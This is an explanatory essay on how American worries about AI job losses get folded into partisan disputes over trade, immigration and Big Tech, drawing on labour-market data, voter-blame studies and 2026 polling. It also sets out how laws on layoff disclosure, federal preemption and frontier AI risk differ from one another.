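# How fears of AI job loss enter partisan politics, and what this does to laws on frontier AI risk

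## What automation anxiety is and which laws are at stake

Automation anxiety is worry that machines, including artificial intelligence (AI), will take jobs or lower wages, whether or not they have yet done so. English textile workers were already breaking machines over it in the 1810s. It rarely becomes a political cause of its own, because politicians usually attach it to a dispute voters already know, such as trade, immigration, the division of wealth or the power of large technology companies. In the United States, they have done the same with fear of AI since about 2025, while legislatures were beginning to write laws on the most capable AI systems. Laws on AI job loss and laws on these systems are both called "AI regulation", so it is easy to mistake support for one for support for the other.

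### One layoff, four stories

Suppose a claims clerk at an insurance company in Ohio loses her job in November 2026. US insurers announced 5,711 job cuts that month, the industry's highest monthly total on record (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*), and Ohio led all states in total job cuts. Her employer has bought software that reads claims and drafts decisions, and has sent part of the remaining work to a contractor in Manila. It also employs some programmers on temporary work visas, and its profits are up. A politician who wants her vote could truthfully point to any of these facts.

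In the trade story, the contractor is to blame. The software matters mainly because it lets a small, cheap team abroad do the work of a whole floor of employees in Ohio, and the remedy is a tax on outsourced services. A politician who cares most about immigration will point to the visa holders who installed the system and will want fewer visas. Someone who cares most about redistribution may accept the software but object to who kept the savings. They would tax the shareholders and pay the money out, perhaps as a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no test of work or need. In the Big Tech story, a few very large companies built the software out of other people's work and then bought enough influence to escape regulation. The remedies range from antitrust suits to a halt on new data centres.

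These remedies don't substitute for one another. A visa cut leaves the savings with the shareholders, and a UBI leaves the work in Manila.

Each story is a frame, meaning an account of a problem that names a cause, a culprit and a remedy. *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces the communication scholar Robert Entman's definition of framing, in which a speaker selects some parts of a situation and makes them prominent, and in doing so promotes a particular diagnosis, moral judgment and remedy. A frame can therefore mislead without containing a false statement, and all four politicians could pass a fact-check.

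Entman calls that prominence in a text "salience". The sense that matters for elections is the one used in the study of voters, where salience means how important people find an issue compared with other issues, as distinct from what they think about it. Many people can share a view on an issue that few consider important. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* cites polling in which 63% of Americans expected AI to reduce employment overall. Yet when Fox News asked voters in April 2026 to name their most important issue, at most 1% named AI, according to the May 2026 essay *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*.

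A political entrepreneur is a politician or activist who takes up an unclaimed issue to win support. A worry that most people share but few vote on gives such a person an opening. Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that he was watching for a political entrepreneur who would dominate either party through the issue of AI, "much like Trump on trade".

### From the 1960s to office software

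The US government also debated job losses from automation in the 1960s. In February 1962 President John F. Kennedy told reporters that keeping full employment while automation replaced workers was the major domestic challenge of the decade, and Congress passed a retraining law the next month. In 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*. It argued that computers joined to machines would break the link between work and income, and it called for a guaranteed income. Congress set up a national commission the same year. In 1966 the commission concluded that technology eliminates jobs but not work, and it blamed weak growth in demand for most of the unemployment of the preceding years. By the time it reported, the unemployment rate had fallen below 4%, and concern about automation faded. The main remedies proposed had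 been retraining and cash payments, and restricting the machines was never seriously debated.

Factory jobs were a central issue in the 2016 presidential contest. US manufacturing employed roughly 17 million people in 2000 and 12 million in 2016. Imports and machines both contributed to the loss, though economists still dispute how much each did. In GZERO Media's account, Donald Trump built a new coalition on blue-collar anger over automation and globalization. But his remedies, tariffs and renegotiated trade agreements, dealt only with globalization, and no candidate campaigned on taxing robots.

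AI has since moved the threat from the factory to the office. Unlike industrial robots, which weld and lift, language models write, summarise, answer customers and produce computer code. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* cites usage data from the AI company Anthropic in which programmers, customer service representatives and data entry workers are the most exposed, while cooks and mechanics have almost no exposure. If that pattern holds, the people at risk are more educated, more urban and more Democratic than the factory workers of 2016. That inference may be wrong, according to the essay, because an office job often bundles many tasks, and a simpler job with fewer tasks may be easier to automate entirely.

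AI developers have also warned of job losses. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that half of all entry-level office jobs might disappear within one to five years, and that unemployment might reach 10% to 20%. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares that forecast with new claims for unemployment benefit. Their four-week average in early November 2026 was 195,000 a week, the lowest on record.

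### What the labour data show

The effect of AI on employment so far looks small for the workforce as a whole, but it may be larger for people starting out in exposed occupations. The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month and sorts their occupations into five groups by how susceptible the tasks are to automation by a language model. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at the firms studied grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a shortfall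 of 15% a year earlier. This happened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, with little rise in departures. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not offer this as a causal estimate. The gap shrinks when they control for education, and it is wider in their payroll sample than in national surveys. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a research review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), offers rising interest rates as a competing explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, and two studies found that hiring in exposed occupations fell after that date but before ChatGPT's release. With further controls, the decline for young workers becomes notable only in 2024. This timing makes AI a weaker explanation for 2022 but a stronger one for later years, when the models could do far more. Other studies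 in the review find almost no effect on employment. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. A large Danish study found that AI changed how workers spent their time but not their employment, hours or earnings. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* found that the mix of occupations was broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's launch.

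However, a calm labour market in a healthy economy is weaker evidence against AI job loss than it seems. Routine jobs such as clerk and machine operator disappeared in bursts, during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not come back. Lichtenberg reports that because of this pattern, economists at Goldman Sachs expect the larger losses from AI to come in the next downturn.

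### When companies blame AI

Layoff announcements were more alarming than payroll figures. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026. That was 21% of the total and more than two and a half times the figure for the same months of 2025. Announced cuts of all kinds fell by 41% over the same period, according to Blumenfeld's figures.

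The AI count also swings more than the spread of a technology plausibly could. It fell from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, and then rose again in November. Goldman's own tally is 208,000 AI layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, compared with some 1.6 million layoffs a month for all reasons. The tally relies on companies' own explanations for their layoffs. It also leaves out jobs that companies quietly chose not to fill, although the payroll evidence points to losses of that kind.

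Some companies that blamed layoffs on AI were shedding people they had over-hired during the pandemic, or wanted cash, as SIEPR notes. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), the business researcher Mark Ma describes a study of hundreds of AI investments and layoffs that US public companies announced over five years. The two rose together, and some companies cut staff to pay for AI they had not yet bought. Those workers lost their jobs because of spending on AI, not because software took over their work.

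Since March 2025, the form that companies in New York file before a mass layoff has included a box for "technological innovation or automation". The National Law Review reports that more than 160 companies filed in roughly the first year and none ticked the box. AI may have played no part in any of those layoffs, but it seems at least as likely that companies left the box blank because they have more to gain from mentioning AI to investors than to a state labour department.

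Misattribution means blaming job losses on the wrong cause, and it can either understate or overstate the role of technology. A voter in 2016 could blame imports for jobs lost to machines, and a voter in 2026 can blame AI for jobs lost because of over-hiring or interest rates. The Ohio clerk has no payroll database, so she relies on her employer's announcement and on what politicians say about it.

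### Three kinds of law

Worker-protection laws govern employers. California's SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, will require companies to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff. The requirement starts in July 2027, and the state will publish a quarterly summary. *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, a note from the employment law firm Littler, reports that the law leaves the 60-day notice period, the size thresholds and the penalties unchanged. If the clerk had worked in Sacramento with the law in force, her layoff letter would have cited AI, but she would still have lost her job on the same day. Connecticut has a similar rule, and in Congress the Democrat Mark Warner and the Republican Josh Hawley have proposed national reporting of AI-related layoffs, as Giella describes. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* found that most state bills on AI and labour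 limit how employers use AI to monitor workers or to make decisions such as hiring and firing. Republican bills lean more toward gathering data and planning for the workforce.

Under preemption, a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject, even if it sets no rule in their place. The Trump administration has pursued preemption through executive orders that seek a "minimally burdensome national policy framework" (quoted in GZERO Media).

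Laws on frontier AI risk apply only to developers of the most capable models. They aim to prevent severe harm, such as harm from a model that helps someone make a weapon or that its developers can no longer control. California's SB 53 of 2025, for instance, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Stronger bills would ban some systems.

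A legislator's vote on one of these laws is poor evidence of how she would vote on the others, because the laws bind different parties and address different harms. An insurer that replaces forty clerks with a cheap, harmless, two-year-old model does nothing that a frontier-risk law would regulate. A developer could meet every safety requirement in such a law and still sell its model to every insurer in the country to replace clerks. So a legislator can support layoff notices because the unions in her district want them, and oppose safety testing because she thinks the danger is science fiction, without contradicting herself.

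Preemption votes are the hardest to interpret. A broad preemption bill could invalidate state rules on layoff notices, safety and child protection together, and a senator may vote against it to protect any one of these, or because they generally dislike Washington overriding the states. If the bill also contains a federal safety standard, a vote for it might be a vote for frontier-risk law. Proposals to pause AI development altogether would affect both jobs and catastrophic risk, since a model that is never built can't replace workers or escape control, but they are a small part of what legislatures consider.

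It is unclear whether fear for jobs helps, hinders or bypasses frontier-risk laws. It would help if voters angry about work gave legislators a reason to defy AI companies and pass safety rules. It would hinder if AI regulation became so tied to one party's fight over trade or wealth that the other party opposed all of it, or if failed forecasts of job loss discredited warnings about other dangers. It would bypass these laws if the pressure went into measures like SB 951, which changes what an employer must write in a layoff notice but does not affect the training of dangerous models.

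## How voters decide whom to blame for lost jobs

People who lose a job, or expect to, form a belief about the cause, which shapes whom they blame and then what policy they want. The Ohio clerk might conclude that software took over her work, hold her employer responsible and want a tax on automation. But she may never have heard about the software, or she may know about it and still want fewer visas, because a government can plainly change visa numbers. She may also decide that no politician can help and stay home on election day.

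Some Americans without work blame technology when a pollster offers it as a reason, but voters rarely bring it up unprompted. *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) cites a 2014 survey of 1,002 people aged 25 to 54 who had no job. About 35% said that technology replacing jobs was a reason they weren't working, and 32% said the same of jobs going overseas. In 2016, the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters, asked people to name the country's most important problem. Only three of the 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology, according to *Misattributed blame?* (Wu, 2021). The questions differ, since the first concerns a person's own life and the second the whole country. Still, people seem to be familiar with the idea that technology takes jobs but not to think of it first, so whoever offers them an explanation could have a lot of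 influence over what they blame.

### Robots and the radical vote

Frey and colleagues tested whether robots had changed how people voted in 2016. They scored 722 local labour markets on their exposure to industrial robots. For each industry, they multiplied its share of local workers in 2011 by the national growth in its robots per thousand workers up to 2015, then added up the results. A labour market with a fifth of its workers in car plants would score 1 from those plants alone if car makers nationally added five robots per thousand workers. The researchers then compared the scores with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties.

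In the simple comparison, each unit of exposure goes with an extra Republican gain of 2.0 percentage points. The estimate drops to 0.5 points when Frey and colleagues control for education, race, manufacturing, Chinese imports and offshoring, and compare counties only with others in the same state. A county at the 75th percentile of exposure scored 0.66 units higher than one at the 25th, so the stricter estimate implies that its Republican gain was about 0.4 points larger. The average county swung to the Republicans by 5.9 points.

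Robots may also have gone to places that were in trouble for other reasons. To address this, Frey and colleagues predicted exposure from each area's mix of industries in 1980, and the estimate rose to 1.3. They also predicted it from robot adoption in ten European countries, but with all the controls included, that estimate is 6.8 with a standard error of 5.9, too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

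The study's best-known result is a calculation that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and with them the election, if robot exposure had barely grown beforehand. This result is fragile because Pennsylvania flips by only a hundredth of a percentage point and the calculation uses the estimate of 1.3. With the estimate of 0.5, only Michigan flips and Donald Trump still wins. The study gives decent evidence that robots added to Trump's vote in some places, but much weaker evidence that they decided the election.

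It is also unclear from county figures who changed their vote. It could have been people who lost their jobs, local business owners who lost customers, or workers who feared they were next. The Republican share could also have risen without anyone switching sides, if the people who stopped voting were mostly Democrats. Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023), in *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US*, looked at federal elections from 2000 to 2016 and found that turnout fell in counties more exposed to robots. Import competition hurt incomes about as much but did not reduce turnout. In the paper's survey experiment, people saw layoffs from automation as more inevitable, which would give them less reason to vote on the issue. *Automation, digitalisation and artificial intelligence in the workplace*, a research review from the Institute for the Future of Work, also concludes that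 people who fall into unemployment and hardship are more likely to abstain. Voters angry about job losses may more often be people who still have jobs and fear losing them.

Data on individuals avoid part of this problem. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They argue that automation creates winners and losers within the same area, so a comparison of regions can miss both. A person's current job is a poor guide to exposure, because robots may already have pushed that person out of a better one. They therefore estimated which occupations each person would probably have held before the robots arrived, and scored the person's exposure by how automatable those occupations are and how fast the country was adopting robots. A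 man with a vocational certificate in an old engineering district would score high even if he now drove a delivery van, while a teacher in the next street would score low.

People more exposed to automation gave more support to the radical right, even when Anelli and colleagues controlled for nativism, worries about status, cultural traditionalism and globalization. Their earlier working paper, *We Were The Robots* (2019), suggests how this might happen. More exposed people had a gloomier view of the economy and their own well-being, were less satisfied with government and democracy, and felt less able to influence politics, but none of these is a belief about robots. The exposure score is also a prediction, so the study does not identify anyone known to have lost a job to a machine.

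Stanig told PsyPost, in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, that he suspected the decline of labour unions partly explained why distress of this kind had not helped the left. He and his colleagues were still collecting data to check this. His suspicion is plausible because unions give laid-off workers an explanation of who is to blame, and workers without a union are more likely to get that explanation from a politician.

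### Blaming foreigners for what machines did

Trump and the European radical right offered tariffs and border controls, but no limits on robots. Wu's explanation is that workers threatened by machines misplace the blame. She matched 2,652 respondents in the 2016 election survey to detailed occupations, using their own descriptions of their work, and gave each occupation a published rating, from 0 to 1, of how likely computers were to take it over. She then checked whether people in jobs at higher risk of automation were more hostile to trade and immigration.

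Respondents at the top of the risk scale had about 1.6 times the odds of giving a more restrictive answer on immigration as those at the bottom, after controlling for education, income, party, the local immigrant population and other factors. For free trade agreements, the figure was about 1.4. Risk had no clear link to views on offshoring, perhaps because 70% of respondents already wanted the government to discourage it.

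Workers in automatable jobs may often also be exposed to foreign competition, in which case they are right to blame it. Wu therefore repeated the analysis with people whose work can't move abroad, such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers, and found that the link was about as strong or stronger. This is good evidence of misplaced blame on trade, but it is less convincing on immigration, since restaurant servers may well compete with immigrants for shifts.

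Political scientists such as Edward Mansfield and Diana Mutz had earlier argued that hostility to globalization stems more from attitudes about other groups than from people's finances. Wu's results partly support this. Ethnocentrism, which she measured by how much more warmly people rated their own ethnic group than others, strongly predicts hostility to immigration but has no clear link to opposition to trade. Automation risk predicts both. Party was also a strong predictor, as each step toward the Republican end of the party scale predicted about two-thirds as large an increase in hostility to immigration as going from the lowest to the highest automation risk. Republicans were also more hostile to trade than Democrats, which went against decades of party doctrine but matched the position of Trump, their 2016 nominee. Many of them had presumably taken their view from him, regardless of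 what was happening in their own jobs.

No one in this survey said whom they blamed, so Wu infers "misattribution" from a correlation. That inference also depends on what caused the losses. Wu cites an estimate that productivity gains from new technology explain over 85% of the manufacturing jobs lost between 2000 and 2010, and trade 13%. Other economists attribute a much larger share to imports, and if they are right, some of the blame was fair.

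Her explanation of why foreigners are easier to blame doesn't depend on that estimate. The news covers a plant that closes and reopens in Mexico, but not one that adds robots year by year. People are readier to see a wall or a tariff as a solution than limits on innovation, which sound harmful. People also like technology. In a 2011 survey, only 6.9% of Americans thought more emphasis on developing it would be bad. And they tend to think their own jobs are safe from it. Two-thirds expected machines to do much of today's work within fifty years, but four-fifths thought their own job would still exist.

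Correcting people's beliefs about the cause of job loss may not change the policies they support. Axios, in *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), describes three studies in which the political scientist Baobao Zhang told people about the jobs that automation might eliminate. Their views on immigration and trade did not change. A later survey experiment, Wu's *Restrict foreigners, not robots* (2023), suggests a reason. Americans regard technology as desirable even when they worry about its effect on jobs, so they turn instead to policies against outsiders that they think will raise wages and employment at home. Their responses depend on party. A clerk may know that software threatens her job and still want fewer visas, because that remedy seems available to her.

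### The same layoff with a different cause

Real layoffs differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell how much the cause matters to voters. In *The source of economic shocks matters for their political outcomes*, Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc (2025) varied only the cause. Between December 2021 and January 2022, they asked about 3,500 Americans to imagine a local company laying off 1,000 people. Each respondent read one randomly assigned cause: the company was moving production abroad, replacing the workers with new technology, or going bankrupt. Respondents then said how far they agreed that political leaders should prevent such layoffs.

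Compared with job losses from bankruptcy, losses from automation raised demand for political action by nine percentage points, and losses from offshoring raised it by 14. So almost a year before ChatGPT's release, Americans saw automation as something politics could address, though they saw offshoring as more political.

The gap was wider when respondents rated what kind of leader would best prevent such layoffs. Offshoring made them about 5% more favourable to leaders with authoritarian traits, such as a willingness to use force or ignore the rules, while automation had no such effect. Neither cause increased the appeal of political outsiders or of leaders who listen to the people, though both were already so popular that their ratings had little room to rise.

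Baccini and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the difference. Offshoring, unlike automation, benefits an identifiable group of foreigners. Voters may also think that stopping a company from leaving the country takes a leader who makes threats. Or people who feel they have lost control may want someone forceful in charge. The experiment can't show which of these explanations is right.

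### Jobs against prices

The imaginary layoff had only downsides. In practice, companies automate or move abroad to save money, and they may pass some of the savings on to customers through lower prices. To see how people weigh job losses against lower prices, researchers can use a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people choose between profiles whose features vary at random.

Suppose the clerk's insurer has two plans. In one, AI handles the claims, premiums fall by 10% and forty jobs in Ohio disappear. In the other, a contractor in Manila does the work, premiums stay the same and no jobs go. A respondent picks one, and then sees another pair with the features shuffled. After thousands of choices, the researchers take every plan that used AI, whatever else was in it, and count how often people picked it. They do the same for the Manila plans. Because a computer assigned the other features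 at random, the AI plans and the Manila plans have the same premiums and job losses on average. Any gap between them must come from the use of AI itself. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Feature | One version | Picked | Other version | Picked | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | AI | 55% | Contractor in Manila | 45% | 10 points |
| Premiums | Fall by 10% | 60% | Stay the same | 40% | 20 points |
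| Jobs in Ohio | Stay the same | 58% | Fall by forty | 42% | 16 points |

These hypothetical respondents would rather see work go to AI than to Manila, and they care about jobs, but slightly less than they care about premiums. Few people would say that if an interviewer asked them directly.

Magistro, Borwein and colleagues ran an experiment for *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization* in which 6,000 Americans and Canadians weighed changes in jobs and prices from offshoring and from generative AI, which produces text and images. In every scenario, price changes mattered to respondents at least as much as job changes. Respondents preferred AI to offshoring. Democrats had the strongest preference, while support among Republicans and Canadians varied more.

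However, the respondents could imagine paying the price in the scenario themselves, while the job belonged to a stranger. The clerk would probably weigh things differently, and so might her relatives and former colleagues. But most voters in any election have no personal connection to any given layoff, so a politician who campaigns against AI job losses has to expect that many of them would accept the losses if the product were cheap enough.

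### Four sets of beliefs about AI

Much of the research on robots infers what people believe from how they vote or what job they do. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, by Borwein, Magistro and three co-authors, instead uses a survey that asked people directly. YouGov surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians in November 2023. Respondents said whether they expected AI to help workers or replace them, and whether they expected wages, hiring, prices and product quality to go up or down.

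The researchers used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups respondents by their pattern of answers. It puts people who expect AI to replace workers, lower wages and reduce hiring in one group, and people who expect better tools, higher wages and cheaper goods in another, whatever their age or income. The researchers decide how many groups to keep and what to call them.

*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro 2026) describes four groups of people. Complementers think AI will enhance what workers can do. Substituters think it will replace workers. Skeptics doubt that it will have the effects its promoters promise, and Uncertains don't know. The difference between the last two groups is unclear, because the Russell Sage Foundation, which funds Magistro's follow-up study, describes Skeptics as people who lack decisive views, which sounds much like being uncertain.

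The main policy choice in the study was between delaying job losses and helping workers adapt. Substituters preferred delay and were more likely to support taxes on automation, heavy regulation of AI and limits on immigration. Complementers leaned toward retraining and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paid job. In the United States, Substituters were more likely to side with the Republicans and Complementers with the Democrats, according to Caltech's LCSSP, a research centre on science and public policy.

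Limits on immigration stand out in that list because they would not stop software from replacing workers. This could be the substitution that Wu describes, in which people who fear automation respond by supporting policies against foreigners. Party may also explain some of the overlap, since substituters lean Republican and Republicans favour such limits anyway. The study measured beliefs and policy preferences at the same time, so it can't show that one caused the other.

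A Substituter who wants heavy regulation of AI presumably wants to save jobs, which is no sign of support for frontier-risk laws.

### Politicians and their constituents

A belief that many voters hold may have little effect on policy if politicians don't share it. The parallel study *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* put similar questions to 1,100 local politicians in Canada and 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians most often thought that technology would complement workers, and they favoured long-term policies. The constituents were more inclined to expect technology to replace workers, and they wanted protection from short-term harm. The gap persisted when the researchers adjusted for key differences in the make-up of the two groups.

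Politicians were more doubtful about AI's economic benefits in places where earlier waves of automation had hit hard. Seeing the local effects may have changed their minds, but voters in such places may also elect more doubtful people. Town councillors in Canada don't write national AI policy, and members of the US Congress hear from far more lobbyists. If the same gap exists in Congress, a political entrepreneur could exploit it.

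In *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?*, Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024) showed people in ten countries excerpts from candidates' speeches. Each candidate promised to protect workers from offshoring, from automation and AI, or from changes in what consumers buy. Some speeches made only this promise, some added populist language, and some added both populist and ethno-nationalist language. Overall, people gave less support to protecting workers from technology than from the other two threats. But all the versions had some appeal among workers who felt vulnerable to technology.

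A candidate who campaigns on automation should expect to gain less support than one who campaigns on offshoring, and most of that support will probably come from people who already feel at risk. A promise that did not mention foreigners also appealed to these workers, so a candidate would not need to bring them up to win these workers over. Many candidates may do so anyway, because anger at offshoring is more widespread than anger at automation.

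### Whether the 2023 beliefs still hold

The causal-beliefs survey took place one year after ChatGPT's release, when few people had seen anyone lose a job to AI. Since then, employers have often named AI as a reason when announcing layoffs, as Giella's figures show. In *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, Dolan (2026) warns against treating the divisions the survey found as permanent, because experience with the tools could soften some fears and confirm others. According to the Russell Sage Foundation, no existing dataset tracks how these beliefs change. Magistro's new project is meant to fill that gap by surveying about 2,000 respondents in each of four waves over 18 months.

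The finding on party lean is probably the least durable. A Democrat was president in November 2023, and the Trump administration has since favored light regulation, which gives Republicans a reason to think better of AI and Democrats a reason to think worse of it. Republican voters adopted their nominee's position on trade within a few years, though most had held their earlier views on trade for much longer than anyone has held views on language models. The link between expecting replacement and wanting restrictions seems more likely to last, since wanting restrictions is a fairly natural response to expecting replacement.

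More contact with AI won't necessarily push opinion in one direction. *What is Work For?* (2026), a newer survey of work and attitudes to AI, measures the threat people see to their own job separately from the threat they see to society. In Denmark, and especially in India, people who actively used AI at work saw a greater threat to their own jobs and a smaller one to society. It is unclear whether using AI caused these views, because the people who use it most tend to have jobs it can do. But the results suggest that workers could become less worried about AI's effect on society while growing more worried about their own jobs.

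The gap between voters' reactions to automation and offshoring may also be out of date. When Baccini and colleagues ran their experiment, "new technology" probably made most people think of factory machines. Wu wrote in 2021 that no prominent politician had fitted automation into a story of us against them. Few voters could have named a company that makes industrial robots. AI comes from a handful of famous companies, and some of their chief executives predict mass job losses on television. If offshoring angers people more because it has a visible culprit, the anger over AI should now be getting closer to that level. That would not follow if people are angrier about offshoring because foreigners gain, at least while the leading AI companies are American. According to McGill University's *Only some kinds of job losses cause voters to elect strong leaders* (2026), Baccini and his co-authors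 plan to study how voters react to job losses from new AI.

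## What polls show about AI job fears, party and voting priorities

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll by the research centre AP-NORC, in which about eight in ten American adults said that protecting workers should be an extremely or very important aim of the government's approach to AI. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that only 16% named AI as a priority for the president and Congress that same month. These results are compatible because the AP-NORC question assumed that the government was dealing with AI and asked what its aims should be, while the other question made AI compete with inflation and healthcare. Supporters of AI laws are likely to quote the larger number, while opponents are likely to quote the smaller one.

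Neither number shows whether the parties disagree. Democrats and Republicans could be equally afraid of AI job losses, or they could disagree about AI even if few of them base their votes on it.

### Fear for the country and fear for one's own job

In a Fox News poll of April 2026, 56% of voters said AI hurts job creation in the United States and 21% said it helps (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). Fewer people fear for their own jobs, though how many depends heavily on the question asked. The table below draws mostly on *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a slide deck from Blue Rose Research, David Shor's Democratic polling firm. The last row comes from *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis 2026), which uses the Gallup Workforce Panel, a recurring survey of US workers.

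| What the pollster asked about | Source | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The government having no plan to protect workers from AI job losses | Blue Rose Research | 79% concerned |
| AI driving down wages for people like you | Blue Rose Research | 72% concerned |
| You or a family member losing a job in the next year because of AI | Blue Rose Research | 56% concerned |
| You or a family member losing a job in the next year | Blue Rose Research | 52% concerned |
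| Your job being eliminated within five years by technology or AI | Bloom and Makridis | 14% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans think it somewhat or very likely |

Blue Rose found that 56% of Americans worry that AI will take a job in their family, while Gallup found that only about 14% of workers think it at least somewhat likely to take their own. The gap is partly due to the different questions. Blue Rose's covered the whole family, and people can worry about losing a job without thinking it likely.

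On the two questions about the next year, concern was four points lower about job loss in general than about job loss caused by AI. It should have been at least as high, because the general question includes jobs lost to AI. Respondents seem to express a feeling about AI when the pollster names it, on top of any worry about unemployment. A politician who names AI can probably produce the same effect.

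People with less to fall back on may see the threat as closer. The New Republic describes a poll of 2,511 working-class voters for Working Families Power, a progressive group. The poll defined class partly by whether a person had savings or other security to survive a job loss. In it, 73% were concerned about AI job losses in the country, and 62% about their own job, their household income or the jobs of people close to them. Including household income and other people's jobs would also raise the 62% figure.

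Many voters also still associate automation with factories. In a January 2026 survey of 1,800 voters by the Alliance for American Manufacturing (2026), an industry and union lobby, 69% agreed that they were concerned about AI's effect on manufacturing jobs, although language models mainly threaten office work. The figure is probably somewhat too high, because people tend to agree with agree-or-disagree questions and the lobby has an interest in the answer.

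Reassurance from government and technology industry leaders doesn't seem to help. Blue Rose found that 67% of Americans distrusted leaders who say AI won't cause widespread job losses, while 26% trusted them. But people who distrust these leaders may not see anything they can do about AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. He said he had no way to control it (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

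### How far the parties differ

Concern about jobs differs little between the parties. In the AP-NORC poll, which interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to protect workers. The manufacturing lobby's poll found 70% of each party concerned about factory jobs. When Blue Rose asked whether the government should prioritise helping displaced workers or helping technology companies innovate, even Trump voters chose the workers by 50% to 24%. The wording favoured that answer, since the pro-innovation option allowed companies to profit "while eliminating jobs in the US".

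The parties differ much more about AI itself. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said it was developing too fast. A week earlier, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans had called its risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In an earlier poll cited by GZERO Media, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Because the questions differed, these polls can't establish how much the gap grew, but at least some of the growth is probably real.

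One likely reason is that voters have learned their own party's position. President Trump has opposed slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain, and in the AP-NORC poll Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to rate competition with other countries as highly important. Another possibility is that Democrats were gloomier in general in 2026. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that in Gallup's October polling Democrats placed more importance than Republicans on most issues, as one might expect of the party out of power.

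Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was the better one on AI. In a July survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 51% said they agreed with neither party's AI policies. Although 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, the Democrats had not gained an advantage from this.

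Many people have no settled view on basic questions of AI policy. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked in February and March whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI, and a third of respondents weren't sure.

About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll also wanted the government to keep AI under human control, again with little difference by party. This is the closest these polls come to the subject of frontier-risk legislation. Safety and jobs got similar support, but respondents could rate every aim as very important, so their answers don't show which of the two they would put first. "Human control" is also vague. Some people may take it to mean that developers can shut down a dangerous model, and others that a person reads their insurance claims.

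### Why Democrats use AI more at work

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to use AI in their jobs. In the Gallup panel, 13.2% of Democrats and 9.6% of Republicans used it at least a few times a week in the second quarter of 2024. By the first quarter of 2026, the shares had risen to 30.1% and 25%, according to the revised abstract by Bloom and Makridis. To test whether the gap is cultural, with Republicans warier of a technology they associate with California, Bloom and Makridis compared Democrats and Republicans who had the same education and did similar work.

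Education accounts for most of the gap in AI use between Democrats and Republicans. In the sample, 57% of Democrats had a college degree, compared with 30% of Republicans, and graduates use generative AI at work about twice as often as other workers. If 35% of graduates and 17% of everyone else used it every week, regardless of party, about 27% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans would be weekly users. These rates are hypothetical, but the five-point gap they produce is about the size of the real one and comes entirely from the difference in education.

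AI use also depends on the kind of work people do. A marketing manager can use a language model for far more of her work than an electrician can, regardless of party. When Bloom and Makridis compared people with the same education in the same broad occupations and industries, the partisan gap reversed, and Republicans used AI more than otherwise similar Democrats. The researchers excluded people who had only ever called themselves independents and assigned other independents to the party they had last named.

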